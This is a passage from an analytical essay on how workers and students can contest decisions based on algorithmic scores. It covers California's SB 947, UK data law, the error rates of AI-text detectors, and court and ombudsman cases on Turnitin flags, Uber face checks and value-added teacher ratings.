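An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The statute does not define "primarily", so whether the employer must have a decision reviewed depends largely on how it describes its own reasoning.

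Corroboration is also easier in California than it sounds. The reviewer may use witness interviews, personnel files or the employee's work, but may instead use the same data that went into the output. At the call centre, a manager could open the refund records, count 41 refunds to one card, and declare the 86 corroborated. That would confirm the software's count but add no evidence of theft, because the software had already counted those refunds and the hotel chain would still be the innocent explanation. A careful manager would phone the hotel, but the statute does not require the call.

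The employer must give a written notice, separate from any other document, when it announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that retaliation is illegal. It must also tell the employee whom to contact. It need not give the score, the evidence or the reason for dismissal, so an employer could send the same notice to everyone it dismisses this way.

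A more useful right lets the employee request "a meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. The clerk could learn from it that the software counted 41 refunds to one card. But the employer must anonymise customers' personal information, and a cautious employer might remove the card digits that would let the clerk recognise the hotel chain. The clerk's best chance of recognising it would then be the dates and amounts. The statute does not require the employer to explain how the system used the data, to hold a hearing or to reconsider the decision.

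Amendments weakened the earlier versions that CalMatters summarises. Workers could at first demand a copy of their most recent twelve months of data, but this was reduced to a description. A copy would have let the clerk check the records independently, whereas a description is the employer's own account of them. The first versions required notice whenever a system assisted in a decision, but the final one requires it only when the employer relied primarily on the system. The amendments also removed workers' right to sue for damages.

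Other changes narrowed who and what the law covers. The bill still covered deactivation when the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) analysed it in April 2026. The final text drops deactivation from the main duties and refers to employees instead of workers, which probably leaves out most ride-hailing drivers, since California treats them as independent contractors. Legislators also dropped a rule, described in an analysis by the California Legislature, against using customer ratings as the only or primary input. They narrowed the original bill's ban on tools that try to predict employees' behaviour to a ban on predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and acting against them for it.

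Under the final version, the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment law, may investigate and issue citations. Earlier versions in effect required this. Public prosecutors can sue. An employer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of $500 per violation, less than a full-time week's pay at California's minimum wage. In court, an official can also seek an injunction and punitive damages, and the Commissioner can order temporary relief while a case is pending. Workers may have an indirect route to court through the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for some labour law penalties on the state's behalf.

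The burden of proof is the statute's best feature for workers. Once an official shows that a system was used, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. To do so, it would need the kind of records that Uber lacked in Amsterdam. The amendments left a flaw in this clause. It applies when a system was used for "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", so an employer may argue that it does not cover an ordinary dismissal, although the end of the same sentence mentions termination.

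Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed SB 7 as too broad and too costly. The objection to advance notice had some force, because a law covering every tool that produces a score could make employers send notices about software that harms no one, and people stop reading notices that arrive constantly. Employers' lawyers make a similar complaint about SB 947. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes SB 947's obligations as "layered on top of the existing regulations". The statute partly addresses this complaint by excusing employers that comply with it from substantially similar notices under other state laws, but they must still follow the state privacy agency's rules on automated decisions.

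California Legislature's *Employment* (2026) lists the California Federation of Labor Unions as the bill's sponsor. The argument for the bill was that software now affects people's livelihoods, and that a person should check its output before anyone loses a job. This is a persuasive answer to the cost objection once the duty is limited to discipline and dismissal, because an employer that intends to dismiss someone for theft should be checking the records anyway, and the notice is a page long. It is less persuasive as a defence of the version that passed, since a worker can receive everything SB 947 requires and still not know the accusation. Unions can negotiate something better, as the statute lets a collective agreement waive its rules if the agreement does so explicitly, sets pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management.

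### Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Britain kept a copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that copy. The new rules still apply only to significant decisions taken with "no meaningful human involvement". If the manager has looked up some of the refunds and listened to the clerk, the call centre will probably say that the involvement was meaningful, and the Act's special protections then won't apply.

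The clerk has one argument under the Act. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example their reliability or behaviour at work. A fraud score is profiling. The more the manager depended on the score of 86, the harder it is for the company to call the manager's part meaningful, even if the manager spent an hour on it. The EU Court asked a similar question in *SCHUFA* about whether a bank draws strongly on a score.

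If the clerk wins that argument, the employer must provide information about the decision, let the clerk comment on it and contest it, and have a human intervene. But the clerk can no longer object so easily to the automation itself. The old law allowed solely automated decisions of this kind only under a few exceptions, while the new one permits them much more generally if the employer provides these safeguards. The tighter limits now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health or religion. The clerk can complain to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, or claim compensation in court.

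If the clerk loses it, they still have the ordinary right to a copy of their personal data, and the copy should include the 86 and the summary. An employee with enough service can also rely on the Acas Code and the law of unfair dismissal, which may lead to a fuller explanation than the California notice.

### What the clerk would be told

The table is based on the case described at the start of this section, in which a manager looked up a few refunds, heard the clerk's side and dismissed the clerk mainly because of the score.

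| Law | Does it cover the dismissal? | What the clerk would be told | Who must tell them, and when | If the employer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes on its face since 2 August 2026, but an employer with older software can dispute it | The software flagged you at 86, and the manager read its summary before hearing you. The manager inferred theft from 41 refunds to one card. | The employer, on request, with no fixed deadline | Complaint to the national authority; penalties under national law |
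| Platform Work Directive | Only if the clerk worked through a platform, in a country that has put the directive into law | Written reasons for closing your account, including the facts behind the accusation, and a contact person who can discuss them. You received the system's main parameters when you started. | The platform, by the day the decision takes effect; a reply to a request for review within two weeks | Correction or compensation; court action; fines up to the GDPR maximum |
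| California's SB 947 | Yes, from 1 July 2027 | We relied primarily on an automated system, and a human corroborated its output. On request: it used your refund records, including 41 refunds to one card. | The employer, with the news of the dismissal; the description of data on request | $500 civil penalty per violation, sought by officials; possible injunction and punitive damages |
| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Probably not, unless the manager's part was not meaningful | Nothing under the Act's special rules. A copy of your data, including the 86, comes from the general right of access. | The employer, normally within a month of a request for the data | Complaint to the Information Commissioner or a court claim; unfair dismissal is a separate claim |

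## Accusations that rest on a detector's score

The clerk's score of 86 led to refund records that a manager could check. But when a text detector flags a student's essay as machine-written, or a face check indicates that the courier holding the phone isn't the account's owner, the accusation rests on the output alone, with no such records to check.

### How a detector reaches a score

Plagiarism software finds passages that match an existing text and shows both, so a student can reply that the passage was a quotation, or that the source is their own earlier essay. A detector of machine-written text has no original to show. The Oxford e-Research Centre's *The question of AI detection* describes a detector's result as a statistical guess based on patterns.

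Early detectors mostly measured how predictable the wording was, because language models tend to choose likely words. The leading commercial detectors now use neural networks trained on examples. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes two of them, GPTZero and Pangram. GPTZero, trained on large collections of human and machine writing, labels a text "ai", "mixed" or "human". Pangram's training paired human texts with machine-written ones that closely resemble them, so that it would learn the remaining differences.

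The percentage on the report is easy to misread. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) explains that Pangram divides a text into segments and scores each one before it labels the whole text. The organisers of the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram to screen papers in 2026, and the score they used was the share of segments that it classified as AI-generated. NeurIPS (2026) warned that 100% meant substantial use of AI in many parts of a paper, not that a machine had written all of it. Such a score measures how much of the text was classified as AI-generated, so a lecturer who reads it as the probability of guilt is mistaken.

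If a student asks why a detector flagged a paragraph, the truthful answer is that it resembles the machine-written texts used to train the detector. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* that scores rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary in a text. This gives the student little to answer, because using long words is not an offence. A report that highlights the suspicious sentences shows where the software found a pattern but gives no reason that the student could dispute.

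The student therefore has to prove instead how they wrote the essay, using notes, drafts or a revision history. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that AI agents can now write and revise a document in stages, leaving a history much like a person's. They also think it unfair to penalise students for lacking drafts that nobody told them to keep.

### How many flagged students are innocent

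Suppose a university screens 10,000 essays, of which 9,500 are human-written and 500 are machine-written. Its detector flags 450 of the machine-written essays, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of human-written essays that it also flags.

| False alarm rate | Machine-written essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Honest share of all flagged essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 450 | 380 | 46% |
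| 1% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 450 | about 10 | 2% |

Even if a detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest essays, about one in six of the students it flags can be innocent, because honest essays far outnumber machine-written ones. A lecturer who knows the 1% rate may wrongly conclude that a flagged student is 99% certain to be guilty. In general, if a share *b* of the essays is machine-written, and the detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the honest ones, the honest share of the flagged essays is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*].

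The result depends heavily on the base rate *b*, the share of essays that are machine-written. If only 100 of the 10,000 essays were machine-written, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 90 of them and 99 honest ones, so just over half of the accused would be innocent. If 1,000 were machine-written, about 9% of the accused would be innocent.

Nobody knows the base rate of AI-written essays. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) reports that the detection company Turnitin found more than 80% AI-written content in 10% of submissions, but that figure comes from a detector, so using it to justify trusting a detector would be circular. In a survey of British undergraduates cited by Do, in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, 12% said they put AI-generated text directly into their work in 2026, up from 3% in 2024. That figure is a share of students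 rather than essays, and it depends on students answering honestly.

A university can put a limit on how many of its flags are mistaken, because it knows how many essays it screened and how many the detector flagged. If the detector flagged 545 of 10,000 and its false alarm rate is 1%, honest essays should account for at most about 100 of the flags, or 18%, whatever share of the essays is machine-written. Bassett and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a university can never know how likely it is that a flagged essay is machine-written. They infer that a detector's result, even combined with signs such as a change in writing style, cannot establish that misconduct is more likely than not, which is the usual standard of proof. At NeurIPS, 273 of 969 submissions scored 100% on Pangram. Audits had put its false alarm rate below 0.1%, which would produce at most about one mistake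 among 969 papers. These estimates hold only if the published false alarm rate is right for the people being screened.

### How accurate detectors are now

Much of the distrust of detectors goes back to 2023, when researchers tested seven of them on 91 English proficiency exam essays by non-native speakers. As Do recounts, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays on average, though they did far better on essays by American pupils. Careful writers in a second language use a narrower range of words and sentences, which made software that measured predictability more likely to flag their work. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector after calculating that the company's own estimate of a 1% false alarm rate implied about 750 false accusations among the 75,000 papers the university had screened in a year.

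The 2023 result is a poor guide to the leading detectors now. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 machine-written ones. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts of scientific papers published before ChatGPT, and it flagged one, a rate of 0.02%. The share of abstracts rewritten by language models that it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Those misses let cheats escape without putting honest writers at risk. Even if a detector missed four in five machine-written essays, a false alarm rate of 0.02% would mean that only about 2% of the flagged essays in the example above were honest.

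These very low rates come mostly from texts that are certainly human because they are old. Nakajima and Mizuno used abstracts from 2009 to 2018, and Turnitin tested its detector on 700,000 papers submitted before 2019. Bassett and colleagues doubt that such tests apply to students who now read AI-written prose every day and may have started to write like it. Consistent with this worry, Karr and colleagues found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of their abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero 8.9%. Pangram's rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. The study cannot show whether the recent authors used AI without saying so or human writing has changed.

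Other evidence makes the second explanation less likely to account for much of the rise. Pangram classified only 1% of the papers accepted by ICLR 2026, another AI conference, as AI-generated. Even if people wrote every word of these recent papers, the false alarm rate on them was at most about 1%. That is reassuring for computer scientists, but it is weak evidence about the rate in other fields, such as theology.

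The false alarm rate also depends on what the university counts as a flag. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled human essays "AI", but GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold when its "mixed" label and low-confidence verdicts were counted too. Running several detectors and acting on any one flag also produces more false alarms. Nakajima and Mizuno built 23 detectors, each with a false alarm rate of 1%, and 11.9% of the human abstracts were flagged by at least one of them.

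A detector can also correctly identify AI use when the student has done nothing wrong. Many universities allow students to use AI to improve their language, and UTS notes that a high score may reflect use that the student disclosed. Karr and colleagues had a language model polish human abstracts, then ran detectors on them. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from the earlier period and 80% from the later one, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The model was asked for a general rewrite to improve the prose, which some universities would forbid and others would allow. When the researchers put all the machine-written and machine-edited texts through a program that disguises AI writing, fewer than 4% were still flagged. A student who openly uses AI to polish their writing can therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who cheats and disguises it.

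Turnitin may also be unreliable at measuring how much of a text is AI-generated. Lucky Atamhenwan tested it on 81 sample essays with different shares of AI text, and the results suggest that such tools overstate light AI use and understate heavy use, according to Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026).

### The figures the accused needs

A student who is told only that "the system gave your essay 84%" has almost no way to judge how strong the accusation is. They need to know what the 84% measures, which score or label the university treats as a flag, and the false alarm rate at that setting for recent writing of the same kind. They also need to know how many essays the university screened and how many it flagged, so that they can estimate how many of the accused are innocent. If the university has investigated earlier flags, the most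 useful figure is the share that turned out to be wrong, provided that the investigations relied on evidence other than the detector's output.

The student should also get the name and version of the detector. Vendors replace versions quickly. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno had tested. A student flagged that month might find at appeal that nobody could run the same version on the essay again. Houston teachers had a similar problem when they could not recalculate their performance scores.

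A student could use these figures to show that a flag proves little, but they couldn't use any figure to show that they wrote the essay themselves. For that, they still need someone to listen to their account of how they wrote it.

### Whether a probability is enough

Even if only one flagged student in fifty is innocent, it may seem wrong to punish a particular student because of that number. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised the problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) with a story about a rodeo. There are 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid, and the organisers issued no tickets. They sue one spectator and have no other evidence about him. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1%, and a civil court decides by what is more likely than not. Yet few people think he should have to pay. If he did, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators in turn and win, including against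 the 499 who had already paid.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the evidence must be causally connected to what the accused person did. A witness accuses the spectator because she saw him on the fence, but his climbing it does not explain why the other 500 climbed it. In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed that good evidence is sensitive to the truth, meaning that it would probably have been different if the accused were innocent. The count of spectators would be almost the same if this man had paid. They connected this with incentives, because a person who will be liable either way has less reason to pay. Martin Smith argued in 2018 that a witness's mistake would need a special explanation, such as bad light or a grudge, but that the man turning out to be one of the 499 who paid would not.

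Michael Blome-Tillmann (2015) offered counterexamples to both the causal and the sensitivity accounts. Frederick Schauer had earlier questioned the distinction between statistical and individualized evidence, arguing that witnesses are also sometimes wrong and that a court that prefers a poor witness to a strong statistic will make more mistakes. Courts also convict people on DNA matches, which are strong evidence largely because a stranger's DNA is calculated to match so rarely.

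A detector's score is better evidence than the count of seats. It depends on the essay the student handed in, so it has the causal connection that Thomson wanted, and most students would have got a low score if they had written the essay themselves. But the few whose own prose resembles a machine's would get a high score either way, and the score doesn't show which students they are. The score also does badly on Smith's test, because a false flag needs no special cause when the vendor expects some fixed share of honest essays to be flagged. A wrongly flagged student therefore has nothing to investigate, whereas someone wrongly accused by a witness can ask about poor lighting or a grudge.

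The strongest reason against punishing someone on a score alone is that they can't answer it, even if the detector's error rate is only 2%. An airline may reasonably search a bag because a scanner beeped, and a university may reasonably talk to a student because a detector flagged their work. But finding the student guilty of cheating requires more than a flag, because anyone blamed for an act is owed grounds they can answer.

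### What universities did with the score

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University, a private university in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024. A tutor in the university's support programme had helped him with it. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%, and the professor gave it zero. Newby denied using AI to write it but said he had used Grammarly, a writing aid. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. The university's academic integrity officer found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop.

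The professor then wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible by default unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and the same officer who had issued the finding rejected the appeal. In Marber (2026), *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, a state trial judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. A New York court will overturn a private university's discipline if it has no rational basis or if the university did not substantially follow its own rules. The judge held that the professor's email undermined the accusation. The university had also denied Newby the adviser its rules promised, ignored the results from the other detectors, and made his right of appeal meaningless.

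The judge did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector was accurate, or on whether a university may rely on a score. The two results of 0% did not prove much either, since detectors miss much machine-written text. *AI use in American newspapers* compared two leading detectors on 1,000 articles and found that they disagreed on 118. In 108 of those, Pangram labelled the article as AI and GPTZero did not. But a university that treats one detector's 100% as proof should give a reason for disregarding another's 0%, and Adelphi did not.

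The Australian Catholic University made accusations on a much larger scale. It registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs, and she believes this was part of the reason she didn't get one. When a paramedic student whose essay scored 84% on the detector asked for more evidence, the university sent the same essay without the highlighting. Officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, but the university has since ended this practice.

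Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But emails and documents obtained by Australia's ABC indicated that the university had regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Broadley also said that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. If nine in ten referrals concerned AI, then accusations of AI use led to a confirmed breach far less often than other accusations did. This doesn't measure the detector's false alarm rate, since the university may have dropped some cases against students who had cheated because it lacked proof. In *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025), ACU told staff that it would turn off the detector on 17 March 2025, at first as a pilot.

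University of Melbourne students cannot see the detector's percentage score or the text it highlights, according to the university's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*. The university says it is wrong to assume that a high score automatically leads to an allegation. But the student union, UMSU, has described a hearing in which a student was asked only why their writing might have come up as AI-generated. The student was expected to explain the detector's result, which the university itself could not do. The university dropped the allegation the following week.

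The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, recommends protections close to those the Adelphi and ACU students lacked. Its *Casework note* tells universities to inform the student in writing of what they may have done and why the university thinks so, and to share all relevant evidence, including detector reports. The university has to prove the misconduct. It should weigh the report against other evidence, let the student explain how they worked, consider whether disability or a first language other than English could have affected its suspicions, and give reasons for both the finding and the penalty.

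The OIA applied these standards in a series of anonymous decisions. In one, it upheld in full a complaint from a student with autism. The student had told the university that its detector had flagged one of their earlier essays, and that the university had then accepted that they had not used AI. That was a good reason to doubt the second flag. The panel examined the new essay itself, but it compared the essay with other work without showing the student all the evidence it relied on, and it gave inadequate reasons. The university later reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

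Universities often follow up a flag with a viva, an oral examination on the essay. A viva can produce evidence independent of the detector, but only if the examiners use it properly. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student who failed a viva and said it was held so long after submission that they had forgotten much of the work. The university had shared no evidence beforehand, and the examiners did not ask how the student had written the essay. In another decision, a panel claimed that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed that the student had admitted only to looking up synonyms on Google. The OIA faulted the university for failing to consider whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers, but it accepted a separate finding that someone else had given the student too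 much help.

Invented references are stronger evidence than a score because anyone can check whether the sources exist. A postgraduate accused on both grounds blamed the references on poor record-keeping and supplied the real sources and earlier drafts. The university relied heavily on the false references without explaining why it rejected this account, and it agreed to reconsider after the OIA raised concerns. Bassett and colleagues suggest the simpler course of charging the student with fabricating references, which is an offence whether or not AI produced them.

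The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had told examiners that they used AI on a dissertation and had not declared it. The student's own account established the breach, so no detector's score was needed. According to the OIA's *Annual Report 2025*, AI had not been an area of rapid growth in its casework, and it rejected 61% of complaints about academic discipline. The decisions it publishes as lessons for universities therefore don't show how often universities get these cases wrong.

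### A face that does not match

A face check turns two photographs into lists of numbers, measures the distance between them, and rejects the match if that distance exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also locks out more genuine users.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, had to send selfies through the Uber Eats app to prove his identity. In 2021 he lost access to his account, and Uber told him that there had been "continued mismatches" between the pictures. He brought a race discrimination claim to an employment tribunal with support from the drivers' union ADCU and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. The Commission and the union were concerned that nobody had told him about the process that led to his suspension or given him an effective way to challenge it. Uber failed to have the claim struck out,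 and in March 2024 it paid him a settlement before the final hearing. It denied that automated checks were the reason he lost access, and said that its process included human review. Because *Manjang v Uber Eats* was settled, no tribunal decided whether the checks discriminated or what Uber should have told him.

The "continued mismatches" were weaker evidence than repeated failures on independent tests would be, because every check used the same software on the same face. If the account photo was poor, or the software worked badly for faces like his, the tenth failure would add almost nothing to the first. Frequent checks also make an occasional failure unremarkable. If software wrongly rejected one genuine selfie in a thousand, independently each time, and each courier took 200 a year, about 18% of honest couriers would fail at least once a year.

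Manjang's accusation was much easier to test than Newby's, because a member of staff could still have checked his identity by comparing the photographs or making a video call. A courier in this position needs to see the rejected selfies and the picture the software compared them with, and to reach a person who will look at both and can restore the account. They don't need the software's numerical measure of the difference. An employer that dismissed one of its own staff after a failed face check, without taking these steps, would have trouble showing the reasonable investigation expected under *Burchell*.

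## What a person needs in order to check and contest a score

A courier who fails a face check can ask somebody to compare two photographs. Few scores can be checked so easily. The clerk's 86 depends partly on how other clerks issue refunds, and a student's 84% depends on texts the student has never seen. Even a clear explanation of such a score may leave the person unable to find out whether it is wrong.

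To contest a decision, the accused must know the allegation, be able to test the output behind it, have enough time to prepare, and reach someone with the power to reverse the decision. A clerk who receives all the refund records on the morning of the hearing has no time to use them. Even with a month to prepare and a sympathetic manager, a clerk who is given only the score, 86, has no evidence to present.

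Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to the system-wide regulation that most American proposals favoured. They classify contestation schemes in two ways, summarised in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025). The first is whether a scheme is a rule, which fixes details such as the notice, the form of a complaint and the deadline for a reply in advance, or a standard, which establishes that people may contest a decision but leaves the procedure for others to decide. The second is whether a scheme sets only a procedure or also states the grounds on which a challenge should succeed.

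Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest a solely automated decision but does not say how, by when, or what would entitle them to win. The Platform Work Directive is more specific, requiring the platform to answer a request for review within two weeks. British unfair dismissal law supplies grounds, since a tribunal can find the employer's belief in the employee's guilt unreasonable. Someone contesting a score needs both deadlines and grounds. A company can meet a deadline by promptly refusing, and good grounds don't help someone whose letter the company can ignore for a year.

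*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways in which a challenge can fail. A person may never learn the reason for the decision, may get a reason but no evidence with which to check it, or may have the evidence but nowhere to take it. A person who can appeal may face a reviewer who has no criteria for deciding who wins, or may win and still not have the decision corrected. Stewart thinks that laws and research on explanation deal almost entirely with the first failure. The list leaves out delay, although a challenge that comes too late also fails. The best-known American case about an employer's scoring system concerns people who had a reason but could not check it.

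### How Houston scored its teachers

In the 2011–12 school year, the public school district in Houston, Texas, began rating teachers partly with a value-added model, a statistical method that estimates how much a teacher has contributed to pupils' progress in standardised tests. According to the federal district court's opinion in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (S.D. Tex. 2017), the software company SAS compared the average growth in the test scores of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is.

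The result was an index that determined which of five ratings a teacher received. An index of 2 or more was rated "well above" average, from 1 up to 2 "above", from −1 up to 1 "no detectable difference", from −2 up to −1 "below", and anything lower "well below".

Suppose a teacher's pupils gained three points less than average. With a standard error of 1.6, the index is about −1.9 and the teacher is rated "below". With a standard error of 1.4, the index is about −2.1 and the teacher is rated "well below" for the same shortfall. The teachers' expert told the court there was no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, although they fall on different sides of the −2 cutoff.

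Pupils' results counted for half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and for 30% in 2014–15. In 2012 the district made low value-added growth a ground for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and defined "ineffective" by their scores. By its own count, the share of these teachers who left rose from 20.3% to 24.4% to 25% over the first three school years, far below the 85% the goal required. The teachers' union identified 12 members who had lost permanent contracts over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or took another post without going through termination proceedings, so no hearing examined their scores.

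### What the teachers could not check

The district gave the teachers an explanation made up of an overview of the idea, a general description of the method, a guide to reading their report, and a list of the pupils linked to them, with the share of each pupil's teaching credited to them. The teachers did not get the equations, the program or the test results of all the other pupils in the comparison. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it to the district either. The district did not audit the scores or hire anyone to do so.

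The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher did, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district conceded that a teacher could not reproduce them either.

The district admitted that a score could be wrong because of a data-entry mistake or a bug in the program, but it would not promptly correct one. It said in its FAQ that changing one teacher's information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and might change every other teacher's report. Judge Stephen Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". If each score depends on all the others, a teacher needs the data behind all of them to verify one.

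Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 appeal by two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed for using cocaine. The only evidence was a laboratory test of their urine, and the samples no longer existed when the controllers wanted their own tests. They knew how the laboratory generally worked and could cross-examine its director, but the appeal court held that due process required a chance to test the results themselves. Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger case in one respect. Nobody outside SAS could recalculate a teacher's score, whereas another laboratory can repeat a drug test on the same sample. The district also acknowledged that academics disputed whether the method measured effectiveness, while few people dispute what a drug test detects.

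The district answered that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed that the company could keep its secrets, but held that they did not excuse the district from its own duties. Under his ruling, a public employer that bases high-stakes decisions on an algorithm too secret for due process has to give up the policy. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the EU Court of Justice instead left an authority or court to weigh secrecy against access. Smith's approach needs no such weighing, because the employer bears the consequences of buying a score that it cannot open to inspection.

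The district had asked for judgment without a trial, and Smith refused it on only one claim, that teachers could not check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly. He did not rule that any score was wrong, and he ruled for the district on the other three claims. He rejected the claim that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools" and one of the teachers' own experts accepted that the scores were correlated with effectiveness as measured by tests. He rejected the claim that the system was too vague because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. The teachers also complained that supervisors had to bring their ratings of classroom teaching into line with the scores, but Smith did not regard this as the kind of classification that equal protection law covers.

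The teachers therefore had a strong claim to be able to check how their scores were calculated, but no constitutional right to a good measure. A teacher might reasonably care more about whether test results measure good teaching than about a typing error, but judges can decide whether a person had a fair chance to find a mistake without deciding how schools should evaluate teachers.

The case never reached trial. The district ended its contract with SAS in 2016. In October 2017 it agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for termination, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. In its press release *Federal Suit Settlement*, the AFT, the national teachers' union, said the restriction applies as long as the teacher "is unable to independently test or challenge the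 score". The settlement therefore still allowed the district to use a score that teachers could test.

### When the calculation is right but the score is not

Sheri Lederman had taught fourth grade in Great Neck, New York, since 1997. For the 2012–13 school year, the state gave her a growth score of 14 out of 20, which made her "effective". The next year it gave her 1 out of 20, which made her "ineffective", although her pupils had done about as well. Her husband, who was also her lawyer, asked the state education department how to appeal and learned that no appeal was possible. She sued, and in May 2016 Roger McDonough, a trial judge on the New York Supreme Court in Albany County, annulled the score in *Lederman v. King*.

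In 2013–14, 61.1% of her pupils met New York's standard in English and 72.2% met it in mathematics, against a state average of 31%. The state replied that she was confusing achievement with growth. Pupils can get excellent results and still improve less than similar pupils elsewhere, and the state's model estimated that 26 of the 32 had done so.

That is a fair distinction, but it works badly for pupils who already get nearly everything right. One of Lederman's pupils scored 394 in third-grade mathematics, in the top percentile, and the model predicted 399 for the next year. The pupil answered 64 questions correctly and two incorrectly and scored 377, and Lederman received 27 growth points out of 100 for that child.

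McDonough found the rating "arbitrary and capricious", the test that New York courts apply to official decisions. The burden of proof was on Lederman. He gave five reasons. The evidence showed bias against teachers whose pupils scored very high or very low. Her class was small, with many high achievers, and such pupils could not show the growth that weaker ones could. The state had not explained the fall in her score from 14 to 1. He found it most telling that the model placed fixed percentages of teachers in each category every year, rating 7% ineffective however much pupils across the state had improved.

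Nothing in this judgment suggests that anyone miscalculated Lederman's score. If the state had let her run the program again with the same data, it would presumably have produced another 1. She won by comparing two years of her own results and submitting statements from five professors about how the method behaved in general. Few teachers have a lawyer in the family or could assemble that evidence. Her next score put her back in the "effective" category.

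Education Week (2016) reported that the ruling appeared to be the first in which a court sided with a teacher in a dispute over evaluation methods. But McDonough ruled only on her score and declined to strike down the whole model. By then, the state had suspended the use of these scores in employment decisions through 2018–19 and introduced an appeal process, so he treated the wider challenge as moot.

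Florida's teachers had an even clearer objection to their scores, but they lost. A 2011 state law required at least half of a teacher's evaluation to come from pupils' growth in standardised tests. Florida designed its model for teachers of English in grades 4 to 10 and mathematics in grades 4 to 8, because only their pupils took the relevant tests two years in a row. Most districts couldn't afford other tests, so they used the same model to rate everyone else. Some teachers were scored on their pupils' results in subjects they didn't teach, and others on the results of the whole school, including pupils they had never taught.

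The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld these teacher evaluations in *Kim Cook v. Gary Chartrand* (2015), better known as *Cook v. Bennett*. It asked only whether officials could rationally have believed that the evaluations would improve schools. They could have thought, for example, that an art teacher might inspire pupils to work harder in English, or that the prospect of a raise might encourage teachers to help the whole school. The teachers conceded that the model could measure some effect of this kind. The court had no doubt that the scheme had produced "some unfair results", but it left legislators to fix them and noted that Florida had already amended the law.

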